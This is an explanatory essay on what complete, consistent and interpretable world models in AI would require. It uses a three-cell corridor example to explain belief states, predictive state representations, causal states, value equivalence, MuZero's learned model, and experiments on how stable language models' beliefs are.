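# Complete, consistent and interpretable world models in AI: what they would require and how they could be learned

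## What is an internal world model?

A world model is an internal structure that represents the state of an environment and, in the fuller sense of the term, predicts how that state changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. If the robot's control network internally tracks its position on a floor plan and uses that position to steer, the network has a fairly modest world model. A network that turned camera images directly into motor commands, without representing the room, would not have one. A system with a good enough model can test an action on the model before risking it in the real environment.

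Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) finds its usage inconsistent across the literature, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives one of the broadest definitions, which covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Even video generators can qualify. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (World Labs, 2026) counts both "renderers", which output only pixels, and "simulators", which output the state itself, as kinds of world model. The buildings in a renderer's drone shot of a city may look flawless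 from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it.

### A corridor with three cells

Most of the vocabulary for world models comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward. We can introduce it with a world of three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. An agent occupies one cell and can move left or right, but if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Its only sensor reads "wall" in cells 1 and 3 and "open" in cell 2.

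The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Here it is only the number of the agent's cell. The *transition function* $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the corridor, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. For example, moving right from cell 1 always leads to cell 2, and moving right from cell 3 always leaves the agent in cell 3. The *observation* is the sensor's output. The cell number is a *latent variable*, a quantity that helps generate the observations but that the agent never observes directly.

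The sensor reading alone does not determine the state. An agent whose sensor reads "wall" may be in cell 1 or cell 3, and a move to the right will produce "open" in the first case and "wall" again in the second. The agent can instead keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the standard treatment in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the agent's past would add any information about where it is now, so the agent can discard its history and keep only three numbers, the probabilities of being in each cell.

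Updating those numbers takes two steps. The agent first pushes its old belief $b$ through the transition function to get a prediction. Then it applies Bayes' rule, weighting each state by the probability $O(s',o)$ of the new reading $o$ in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

Suppose the agent starts with no idea where it is, reads "wall", and moves right.

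| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the reading "wall" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After the move right, before the next reading | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If the next reading is "open" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| If the next reading is "wall" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The half of the agent's probability that was on cell 1 moves to cell 2, and the half on cell 3 stays there because the wall blocks the move. The next reading will therefore identify the agent's cell. A reading of "wall" now means the agent is in cell 3, whereas one step earlier the same reading left cells 1 and 3 equally likely.

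That outcome depends on motors that never fail. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar corridor of four cells in a row, where only the third, the goal, looks different and moves go the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts with equal belief in the other three cells, moves east and does not see the goal should assign them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent's belief concentrates on the last cell but never reaches certainty, however many times it moves east without seeing the goal.

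### A short history

Before AI was a field, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it. By a model he meant a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the tide. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to show that such a model is necessary. They proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators of a system acts as a mapping of that system's events, a weaker result than many readers take from the title. Early AI programs had hand-written world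 models. These did not scale beyond toy settings such as blocks on a table, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them altogether, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts.

Neural networks offered a way to learn the model instead. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) trained one network to predict the future inputs of a second network, the controller, and presented this as an extension of earlier work on system identification by Werbos and others. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, published the same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) improved plans by gradient descent through a chain of learned world models. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the term "world model" back into fashion. Its agent learned to play a simple video game inside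 its own model's simulation of the game and then played the real one.

### Models by design and models by accident

Ha and Schmidhuber built their world model as a separate module. For a car-racing game, a vision network compressed each frame into a code of 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, learned to predict the probability distribution of the next code from the present code, the action and that hidden state. The two networks had about 4.8 million parameters in total. They learned from 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, and their training did not use the game's reward. Only the controller, a linear function with 867 parameters, was trained on the reward.

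Nobody had to label the frames. Training a network to predict one part of unlabelled data from another is called *self-supervised learning*. Video supplies plenty of material for it, because each frame can be used to check a prediction made from the earlier ones.

A world model can also form unplanned in a network trained for something else. Every trained network encodes its input as a pattern of internal activity, called a *representation*, and part of this pattern may come to correspond to the world the data came from. Li and colleagues discuss a 2017 case in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. When the researchers held it at 0, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at 1, it produced positive text. Later researchers looked for a representation of the board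 inside a network that had learned to play Othello. Large language models are the obvious place to look next because, as Zhu observes, the text they learn to predict is full of events, actions and consequences.

When designers build in a module to serve as the world model, they know where the model is supposed to be, but the module may not be a world model. Li and colleagues remark that, in the stricter sense they use, the networks of Ha and Schmidhuber do not necessarily contain one.

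A separate distinction is between representing the state and predicting how it changes. A network in the corridor might represent only the fact "cell 3". To predict change, it would also need the transition function, including the rule about walls. The neuron in the review network only represents state, while the car-racing module does both. With only the code of the current frame, the car-racing controller averaged 632 points over 100 trials. Adding the recurrent network's hidden state raised the average to 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. The hidden state also carries memory of earlier frames, so the comparison cannot separate the value of predicting from the value of remembering. The Physical Intelligence Team describes how each ability can fail on its own. A model may infer the right compact state but render it badly, while a video generator may produce striking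 futures but lose track of hidden state and causal structure.

### A definition that experiments can check

Anyone who suspects that a network has formed a world model it wasn't designed to have must define what would count as finding one. Li and colleagues wrote their definition for this purpose. It covers only the state of the world, and they left actions and their results to later work.

Call the world $W$. An observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input $X$; for the vacuum cleaner, $\alpha$ is the camera. Now cut the network at some layer. The part before the cut, $f_1$, carries the input to a space of internal activity $Z$, and the part after it carries $Z$ to the output $Y$. The space $Z$ contains a world model $M$ if there is a map $\varphi$ that simplifies the world into $M$, and a map $g$ that reads $M$ off the internal activity, such that for every state $w$ of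 the world

$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big).$$

One can get from the living room to a point on the floor plan directly, by looking at where the robot is, or indirectly, through the camera, the first layers and $g$. Both routes must arrive at the same point, at least to a good approximation, since real networks are never exact. Interpretability researchers call $g$ a *probe*, a simple function, often linear, that they train to read a given fact off a network's internal activity.

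$g$ must be simple because otherwise one could pick any $g$, define $\varphi$ as the output of the long route, and conclude that every network contains a world model of something. A powerful $g$ also causes a subtler problem. $Z$ may retain traces of the raw image, and a large enough probe could work out the robot's position from those traces by itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter fixes in advance. For $g$, the usual choice is linear functions. For $\varphi$, where nobody can describe the world mathematically, they accept functions that a person can understand, and admit that this family is somewhat vague.

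Even if a simple function can read a fact off a network's internal state, the network may not have computed that fact, because the input may already contain it in an equally simple form. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no function of the same simple class can read $M$ directly off the input $X$. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear layout of geography and social relations, so finding a linear map of the world inside a language model doesn't show, without further tests, that the model learned it. Similarly, a theorem by Takens shows that, under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state of a physical system with $n$ dimensions.

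The corridor illustrates both points. Suppose a network receives all the moves and readings so far and predicts the next reading, and $M$ is the cell number. When the first reading is "wall", the definition cannot hold exactly for any network, because cells 1 and 3 produce the same input and therefore the same internal activity, so no $g$ can recover the cell number from it. A coarser $M$, with only the values "at an end" and "in the middle", would satisfy the definition.

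After one move, the cell can be recovered from the move and the observation that follows it. "Open" means cell 2, "wall" after a move left means cell 1, and "wall" after a move right means cell 3. A linear classifier can therefore read the cell off the raw input. If $w$ is 1 for "wall" and 0 for "open", and $m$ is $-1$ for left and 1 for right, then cells 1, 2 and 3 can be given the scores $-m$, $2-4w$ and $m$, and the correct cell always has the highest score. Finding the cell in $Z$ with the same type of probe would thus be no evidence of learning. If the experimenter instead requires a linear formula for the cell number, the raw input no longer suffices, because the position relative to the middle cell is the product $wm$, and the same network could pass. The outcome therefore depends on which probes count as simple. In a corridor of four cells, the last move and observation no longer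 determine the cell, since "open" after a move right fits both cell 2 and cell 3, and the network would have to use more of its history.

Li and colleagues add two further conditions. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the network's output either, which means the task did not force the network to have it. It is *causal* if the later layers use it, as they did in the review network, where changing one neuron changed the mood of the text.

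A network could meet all of these conditions with a world model that is incomplete, inconsistent, or only partly interpretable. A world model is complete if it distinguishes all states that can lead to different futures and gives the right probabilities for what follows each action in each state. It is consistent if its parts agree with one another; for example, two histories that end in the same cell with the same certainty lead to the same predictions. It is interpretable if a person can read off both the present state and the rules for how it changes, using methods simple enough that they add no information of their own.

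## What would make a world model complete?

A world model cannot contain everything and does not need to. Zhu gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures the aspects of the weather that matter for forecasting and ignores the rest. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* includes this limit by defining a world model as a compression of the physical world's changes of state, made with finite computing resources. A model can therefore be complete only relative to some set of questions, if it leaves out nothing that matters for answering them. In the corridor, a model that stores only the latest sensor reading is complete for determining whether the agent is at an end, but badly incomplete for predicting what the sensor will read after a move to the right.

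### When the past has nothing to add

The most demanding set of questions that is still useful covers every experiment the agent could run from now on. Researchers call such an experiment a *test*: a sequence of actions together with a sequence of observations. The test succeeds if the agent performs the actions and gets exactly those observations. Let $h$ be the agent's history so far and $z(h)$ the internal state it has computed from that history. The internal state is *sufficient* if, for every test of every length,

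$$P(o_1,\dots,o_k \mid h,\, a_1,\dots,a_k) = P(o_1,\dots,o_k \mid z(h),\, a_1,\dots,a_k).$$

The history then adds nothing to $z(h)$, just as it adds nothing to a belief state. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* concludes that, for any reasonable way of penalising prediction errors, the best strategy can use sufficient states alone. The same states therefore still work when the user changes the question, as long as it concerns future observations.

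Sufficiency alone does not make a world model, because a full recording of the past satisfies the equation trivially. The model also needs a rule that turns $z$ into the probability of each test, and a rule that updates $z$ from the newest action and observation without going back to the recording.

Good next-step predictions don't establish sufficiency either. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows that the random bit is next and an observer who has no idea where the source is in its cycle both give 0 a probability of 1/2, but only the first knows that the next bit will be followed by a 0 and then a 1.

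### Three ways to write the state down

The belief state is sufficient, but computing it requires listing the hidden states and knowing the transition and observation probabilities. It can also include information that prediction doesn't need. If a designer describes cell 2 as two cells, 2a and 2b, that behave identically, the belief state now has four numbers, but the division of probability between 2a and 2b doesn't affect any prediction.

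*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) replaces hidden states with predictions. In a *predictive state representation*, or PSR, the internal state is a list of the probabilities that chosen tests will succeed. The tests "move right, see open" and "move left, see open" are enough for the corridor. The first succeeds only from cell 1 and the second only from cell 3, so the pair of outcomes is (1, 0) in cell 1, (0, 0) in cell 2 and (0, 1) in cell 3. When the agent is unsure of its cell, the first number is the probability of cell 1 and the second is the probability of cell 3. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability of cell 2, so the pair is enough to recover the whole belief state.

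| History | Belief in cells 1, 2, 3 | "Right, open" | "Left, open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Wall" | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Wall", right, "open" | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wall", right, "wall" | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Wall", left, "wall" | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that kept only the latest reading would merge cells 1 and 3, whose pairs differ in both entries.

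The agent can update the pair without any reference to cells. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of a test $q$ is

$$P(q \mid h\,a\,o) = \frac{P(a\,o\,q \mid h)}{P(a\,o \mid h)},$$

and both terms on the right are predictions that the old state already supplies. Take an agent that has read "wall", moves right and reads "wall" again. Beforehand, the test "right, wall" had a probability of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The longer test "right, wall, left, open" also had a probability of 1/2, since in this corridor a move left always shows "open" once a move right has shown "wall". The ratio is 1, which is the new entry for "left, open".

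Littman and colleagues focused on linear PSRs, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. A weighted sum cannot include a constant term, such as the 1 in the subtraction above, so a linear PSR of the corridor needs a third test, such as "right, wall". Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states.

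Their own example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the agent one step left or right at random. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position, and the sensor reads 1 only if the agent was already there. The probability of reading 1 on a reset is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 with more floats. No fixed window of recent events determines this probability, because the last reset may have happened arbitrarily long ago. A linear PSR needs five tests for this example, but a PSR with a nonlinear update rule needs only two.

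Predictions can also describe some systems that hidden states cannot. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2004) treat a system as an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. The table's rank is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others, and it equals the number of tests that a linear PSR needs. A model with $k$ hidden states can only produce a table of rank $k$ or less, but there are systems of rank 3 that no finite number of hidden states can reproduce. A PSR can reproduce them because its weights, unlike the probabilities of moving between hidden states, can be negative.

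The third version comes from computational mechanics, which has roots in statistical physics. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same *causal state* if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. They proved that this is the unique simplest grouping that loses no predictive power. Their version has no actions, so an agent needs the extension to systems with inputs that Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) developed in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*.

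The theory also gives the amount of memory a complete model needs. A biased coin has a single causal state and requires zero bits, however unpredictable its tosses are. A strict alternation of 0s and 1s has two causal states and requires one bit. A complete model can therefore be very small, and it can predict poorly as long as nobody with access to the full past could predict better.

The five rows of the table above are the corridor's five causal states. Two of them are states of partial or total ignorance about the cell, which fits Shalizi and Crutchfield's remark that the grouping separates "different conditions of ignorance about the future". In any given world, the belief state determines all the predictions, and the predictions determine the causal state. The causal state also determines the predictions, but it need not determine the belief state, as the split of cell 2 into 2a and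 2b shows.

A PSR describes each causal state with a list of predictions instead of just a label, which matters when an agent's motors can fail. In the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, each further move east without seeing the goal then produces a slightly different distribution, so there are infinitely many causal states. Littman and colleagues' theorem shows that a PSR still needs at most four predictions.

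Despite their name, causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would have happened under other circumstances only if the system is fully observed, as *Causal blankets* (2020) points out. All three versions also leave out facts that no test can detect. If somebody paints the corridor's ceiling and the sensor does not register colour, a sufficient state contains no information about the paint. If the agent's reward depended on the paint, the designer would have to include the reward among the observations.

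### Keeping only what the task needs

Predicting every observation can waste capacity. For example, a robot that washes dishes does not need to track the kitchen's wallpaper (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*). *Bisimulation* makes this idea precise. It puts two states in the same class only if each action gives the same expected reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class. The second condition makes it safe to plan with classes, because it separates states whose rewards are the same now but would differ later.

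Zhang and colleagues equate the causal states with the coarsest bisimulation. This holds if equivalent states must match in their observations. If they only have to match in their rewards, bisimulation can be much coarser, and if the reward is zero everywhere, all states fall into one class. Wallpaper that the robot can see and that stays up for years would be part of every causal state, but reward-based bisimulation drops it. The robot would then lack information it needs if its owner later asks it to redecorate.

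*Value equivalence*, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demands even less. Many planning algorithms use a model for only one calculation, the Bellman update. Given a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the update computes

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

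the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of the state it leads to, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. They may disagree about everything else.

Suppose the agent in the corridor knows its cell and earns a reward whenever it enters cell 2. By symmetry, cells 1 and 3 are equally valuable. A faulty model wrongly predicts that pushing against the right-hand wall moves the agent from cell 3 to cell 1. The planner compares actions only by the value of the cell they lead to, so the faulty model yields the same plans as the true one. If the goal is instead to spend as much time as possible in cell 3, the right plan is to keep pushing against the wall. An agent that plans with the faulty model will step out to cell 2 and back,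 and so spend only half its time in cell 3.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of both, only the true model can remain. The corridor has six combinations of cell and action. Each has a probability distribution over three cells, which leaves two free numbers per combination and twelve in all. If the rewards are known, requiring correct updates under all policies for one non-constant function removes one free number per combination. A second, suitably different function removes the other, leaving only the true model. Adding policies and functions can therefore make the requirement stricter until it amounts to full completeness.

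There is a good argument for aiming for less than a complete model. A small model cannot get everything right, and the usual training method looks for the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, regardless of which errors matter. Grimm and colleagues showed that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is among the candidates.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known application. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the aim as an abstract model in which planning is equivalent to planning in the real environment. MuZero's network learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search would choose, but its training does not require it to reproduce the board or the screen. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*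 (2020) added that requirement, which made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change MuZero's behaviour.

The resulting model is narrower than MuZero's scores suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 more on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for various policies with the real ones. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how much planning with the model can improve the current policy. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors by favouring moves that the policy network already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate.

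More data would not necessarily fix this. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) shows that MuZero-style training objectives, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

A model can leave out even the values. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) calls two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, in every state and for every goal on a given list. An agent that ignored all differences between such environments could choose near-optimal actions but could not predict what would happen. That may be enough for a machine with one fixed task. Sufficiency is the safer target for a model that people want to consult, or that must serve goals nobody has thought of yet, because defining it does not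 require listing the goals in advance.

### What a model inside the world cannot hold

A real agent is part of the world it models, unlike the agent considered so far. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that modelling the world in every detail would then require the agent to model itself in every detail, and that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Counting states makes the argument exact. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible contents. If the memory is inside the corridor, the world has $3 \times 2^n$ states, one for each combination of cell and memory contents, so the memory cannot have different contents for each state of the world.

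This rules out a perfect copy of the world but not a sufficient model, which only has to distinguish between histories that lead to different futures. An agent could also know itself in compressed form. Some programs print their own full source code, and an agent could similarly store the exact rules by which it works, even though it has no room for a second copy of its current state.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) raises an objection that applies to models of any size. He describes observation, prediction and memory with a single scheme, the *inference device*, which someone sets up to address a question and which then answers yes or no. Because the device and its answer are part of the universe that the question is about, there is always a question it cannot answer correctly, such as "will your answer to this question be no?" A "yes" would be wrong because the device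 did not answer no, and a "no" would be wrong because it did.

The result holds even without chaos or quantum randomness, and even with unlimited computing power. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to believe that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. The sense is limited because the impossible question concerns the device's own output, and a second device may be able to answer it. The result implies nothing about predicting weather or dishes. In practice, the difficulty is most likely to appear when a model's output changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road.

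Other agents can also make a world model incomplete. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI itself lies outside this class, so a world that contains a second AIXI may lie outside it too. If it does, the agent never considers the true world, which Demski and Garrabrant call the realizability problem. The theorems that guarantee AIXI's performance then no longer apply, though AIXI might still perform well.

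Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is that the world is bigger than the agent, which may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. The agent should instead keep adapting, using its capacity for its current situation. Completeness would then be local and temporary, and the model would only need to be sufficient for the tests the agent is likely to run soon. The hypothesis is plausible for a city but false for the corridor. Larger networks may not remove the limit. *The World Is Bigger!* constructs a setting in which being embedded in the environment constrains an agent whatever its capacity, but this does not show how much the constraint would reduce performance in other settings.

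### Marking what the model does not know

An incomplete model does less harm if its gaps are visible. A belief state already shows one kind of gap. After the first "wall", it assigns probability 1/2 to each of cells 1 and 3 because the agent does not know which end it is at.

Designers can treat uncertainty about the rules in the same way, by making the rules part of the hidden state. Suppose the agent starts at the left end of a corridor that is equally likely to have three cells or four. Its second move to the right will show "wall" in the shorter corridor and "open" in the longer one, so the model should give each reading a probability of 1/2. A door that opened and closed at random would also give 1/2, so this probability alone does not distinguish ignorance from chance. But if the agent walks back and repeats the walk, the corridor is certain to give the same reading, whereas the random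 door would do so only half the time. The right probabilities for such repeated tests therefore show which uncertainties more experience could resolve.

It is harder to mark a gap that none of the model's hypotheses covers, because the probabilities in a belief state always add up to 1 over the possibilities on its list. The denominator of the Bayes update, $P(o \mid a,b)$, can still reveal such a gap, because it is the probability that the model gave to the reading that arrived. If the model allows only three cells, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right twice has zero probability of reading "open" both times. If it does, the update would require a division by zero, which shows that the list is wrong. If the model includes unreliable motors, no single reading is impossible, so the agent has to watch for a run of readings that is less probable than expected under the model.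 A designer can also reserve some probability for "none of the above", attach vague predictions to it, and let its share grow when the listed hypotheses predict badly.

These methods cannot flag an event before it happens. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training dataset, and until the first failure there is no surprising reading to detect. The model therefore also needs a record of the states and actions in its training data and, if it is a value-equivalent model, of the policies and goals its designers fitted it to. MuZero's search contains a crude substitute for this record. It favors moves that the policy network rates highly, and He and colleagues observe that this preference indirectly takes the model's uncertainty into account. With an explicit record, a planner could distinguish a move that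 the model has good reason to predict will turn out badly from one that rarely occurred in training.

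## What would make a world model consistent?

A world model is consistent when its parts agree with each other, so an engineer can check consistency without looking at the world. A model can distinguish every state that matters and still be inconsistent. Suppose the agent in the corridor keeps one record of its position for planning and another for answering questions, and the first puts it in cell 3 while the second puts it in cell 1. Both records are complete, but at least one must be wrong. Consistency has four main forms, and a model can have some without the others.

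### Four kinds of consistency

A model is *logically consistent* if all the facts it stores could be true together. A model of the corridor fails if it stores both "the agent is in cell 3" and "a move right will show 'open'", because the rule about walls excludes the combination. Checking facts in pairs is not enough. Any two of "not in cell 1", "not in cell 2" and "not in cell 3" are compatible, but all three together leave no cell for the agent. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program using ordinary deduction could prove any claim about the corridor from these three facts. Some designs require more than the absence of contradiction. For example, the Apperception Engine, a program that explains sensory data with readable rules, has "unity" conditions that tie its objects and concepts together.

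*Probabilistic consistency* means that the model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability. No probability is negative, the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, and the probability that one of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Together with the usual definition of conditional probability, these rules imply the *law of iterated expectation*. Let $x$ be what the model has observed, $\theta$ some claim, and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the possible answers to a further question. Then

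$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_j P(\theta \mid x, z_j)\,P(z_j \mid x).$$

A claim's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose the agent has just read "wall", is about to move right, and assigns a probability to the claim that it is now in cell 3. If the next reading is "wall", that probability will rise to 1, and if it is "open", it will fall to 0. So if the model gives each reading a probability of 0.50, it must give the claim 0.50 too. Suppose it gives the claim 0.60 instead. A bookmaker who trades at the agent's own prices can then sell the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays \$1 if the agent is now in cell 3, and buy from the agent a ticket for 50 cents that pays \$1 if the next reading is "wall". Either both tickets pay or neither does, so the payouts cancel and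 the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. A planner can lose in the same way without a bookmaker if it uses 0.60 in one calculation and 0.50 in the next.

*Temporal consistency* concerns predictions over different stretches of time. A forecast two steps ahead should match the result of forecasting one step and then another:

$$T_2(s, a_1 a_2, s'') = \sum_{s'} T(s, a_1, s')\,T(s', a_2, s'').$$

If a designer trains separate networks for short and long forecasts, their predictions may not satisfy this equation. For example, the one-step rule predicts that two moves right from cell 1 lead to cell 3, so a two-step network that predicts cell 2 is inconsistent with it. A consistent model must also represent things as continuing to exist, and processes as continuing to run, while no sensor detects them. A model that deletes cell 1 from its map as soon as the agent leaves that cell fails this requirement.

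The last kind is *consistency across contexts*, which means that a model should give a fact the same probability however a user asks about it. If cell 3 is the right-hand end, a model is inconsistent when it gives 0.9 to "the agent is in cell 3" and 0.6 to "the agent is at the right-hand end", even if its probabilities add up to 1 within each wording. A model should also make the same predictions after any two histories that end in the same state. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model treats the two histories as equivalent.

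### From accurate steps to a faulty whole

A model can have a low error rate at each step and still be likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long sequence. If each of 100 steps is right with an independent probability of 0.99, all of them are right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. For a 90% chance of getting all 100 steps right, the model's error rate could be no higher than about one in 950 steps.

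The share of flawless runs depends a good deal on whether errors are independent. With a 1% error rate, runs of 100 steps average one error each, but the share of flawless runs could be anywhere from zero, if every run has exactly one error, to 99%, if the errors all fall in the same few runs. Systems that generate a scene frame by frame have correlated errors, because each wrong frame becomes part of the input for the next. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), who announced Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a system for generating explorable scenes, write that this method is generally harder than generating a whole video at once because inaccuracies tend to accumulate. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, so one minute takes 1,440 frames. Even if each frame had an independent 0.999 probability of being right, the probability of a flawless minute would be only 0.24.

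The environment also affects how long an error lasts. In the corridor, two moves right bring the agent to cell 3 from anywhere, which erases any earlier mistake about its position. If the cells formed a ring without walls, a mistake of one cell would persist until a reading corrected it.

These errors make a prediction false, but they make the model inconsistent only when they stop its parts from fitting together. For example, a robot mapping a square city block might measure every corner as 91°. Each measurement is off by only about 1%, but they add up to 364°, and the corners of a flat four-sided block must add up to 360°, so no flat map can match all four measurements.

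### Consistent and false

A consistent model can still be wrong, because consistency checks compare the parts of a model with one another and miss any error that all the parts share. An agent in a three-cell corridor could have a four-cell model of it that is just as consistent as the correct one. Similarly, someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails obeys every axiom of probability, so no bookmaker can guarantee them a loss. But if the coin is fair, a ticket that pays $1 on heads, which they would consider worth 90 cents, returns only 50 cents on average.

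Inconsistency, however, always means that something is wrong, and engineers can find it without labelled data. Removing it can also improve accuracy. The agent that gave 0.60 to cell 3 and 0.50 to the reading "wall" could change both numbers to 0.55. The sum of their squared errors would then fall from 0.41 to 0.405 if the agent is in cell 3, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is not. The agent can therefore make this small improvement without knowing which cell it is in.

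### How steady are the beliefs of language models?

Language models are easy to check this way because researchers can ask them the same question many times, in fresh conversations. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate logical and probabilistic axioms less often than smaller ones. Three sets of experiments from 2026 give more detail, though two used models that are now old.

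*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a guessing game. The researchers gave a model ten numbers, or ten named things, and told it to pick one in secret. A second model then tried to find the target with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model which item it had picked, but did so in a copy of the dialogue that they then discarded, so that their question could not affect the game.

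| Model (release) | Turns on which the pick changed: numbers / things | Dialogues with contradictory answers: numbers / things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 43% / 23% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 100% / 12% | 0% / 3% |
| Seed-1.6 (June 2025) | 17% / 11% | 43% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 38% / 38% | 81% / 41% |

The model's pick changed at least once in nearly every dialogue. Versions of the models that reason step by step did better in some cases and worse in others. GPT-4o's answers never contradicted each other, yet its pick changed on 43% of turns in the number game.

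One explanation is that GPT-4o never picked anything. It may have kept several candidates open, all compatible with its answers so far, and named one only because the probe required it. That would be a coherent belief state, but it would still not follow the instruction to choose. Picks stayed the same when the dialogue included the target, which fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B. With a penalty for departing from the first probe's probabilities, its pick changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction. Ordinary training on the probe answers reduced contradictions to 14% of dialogues, but the pick still changed on 32% of turns.

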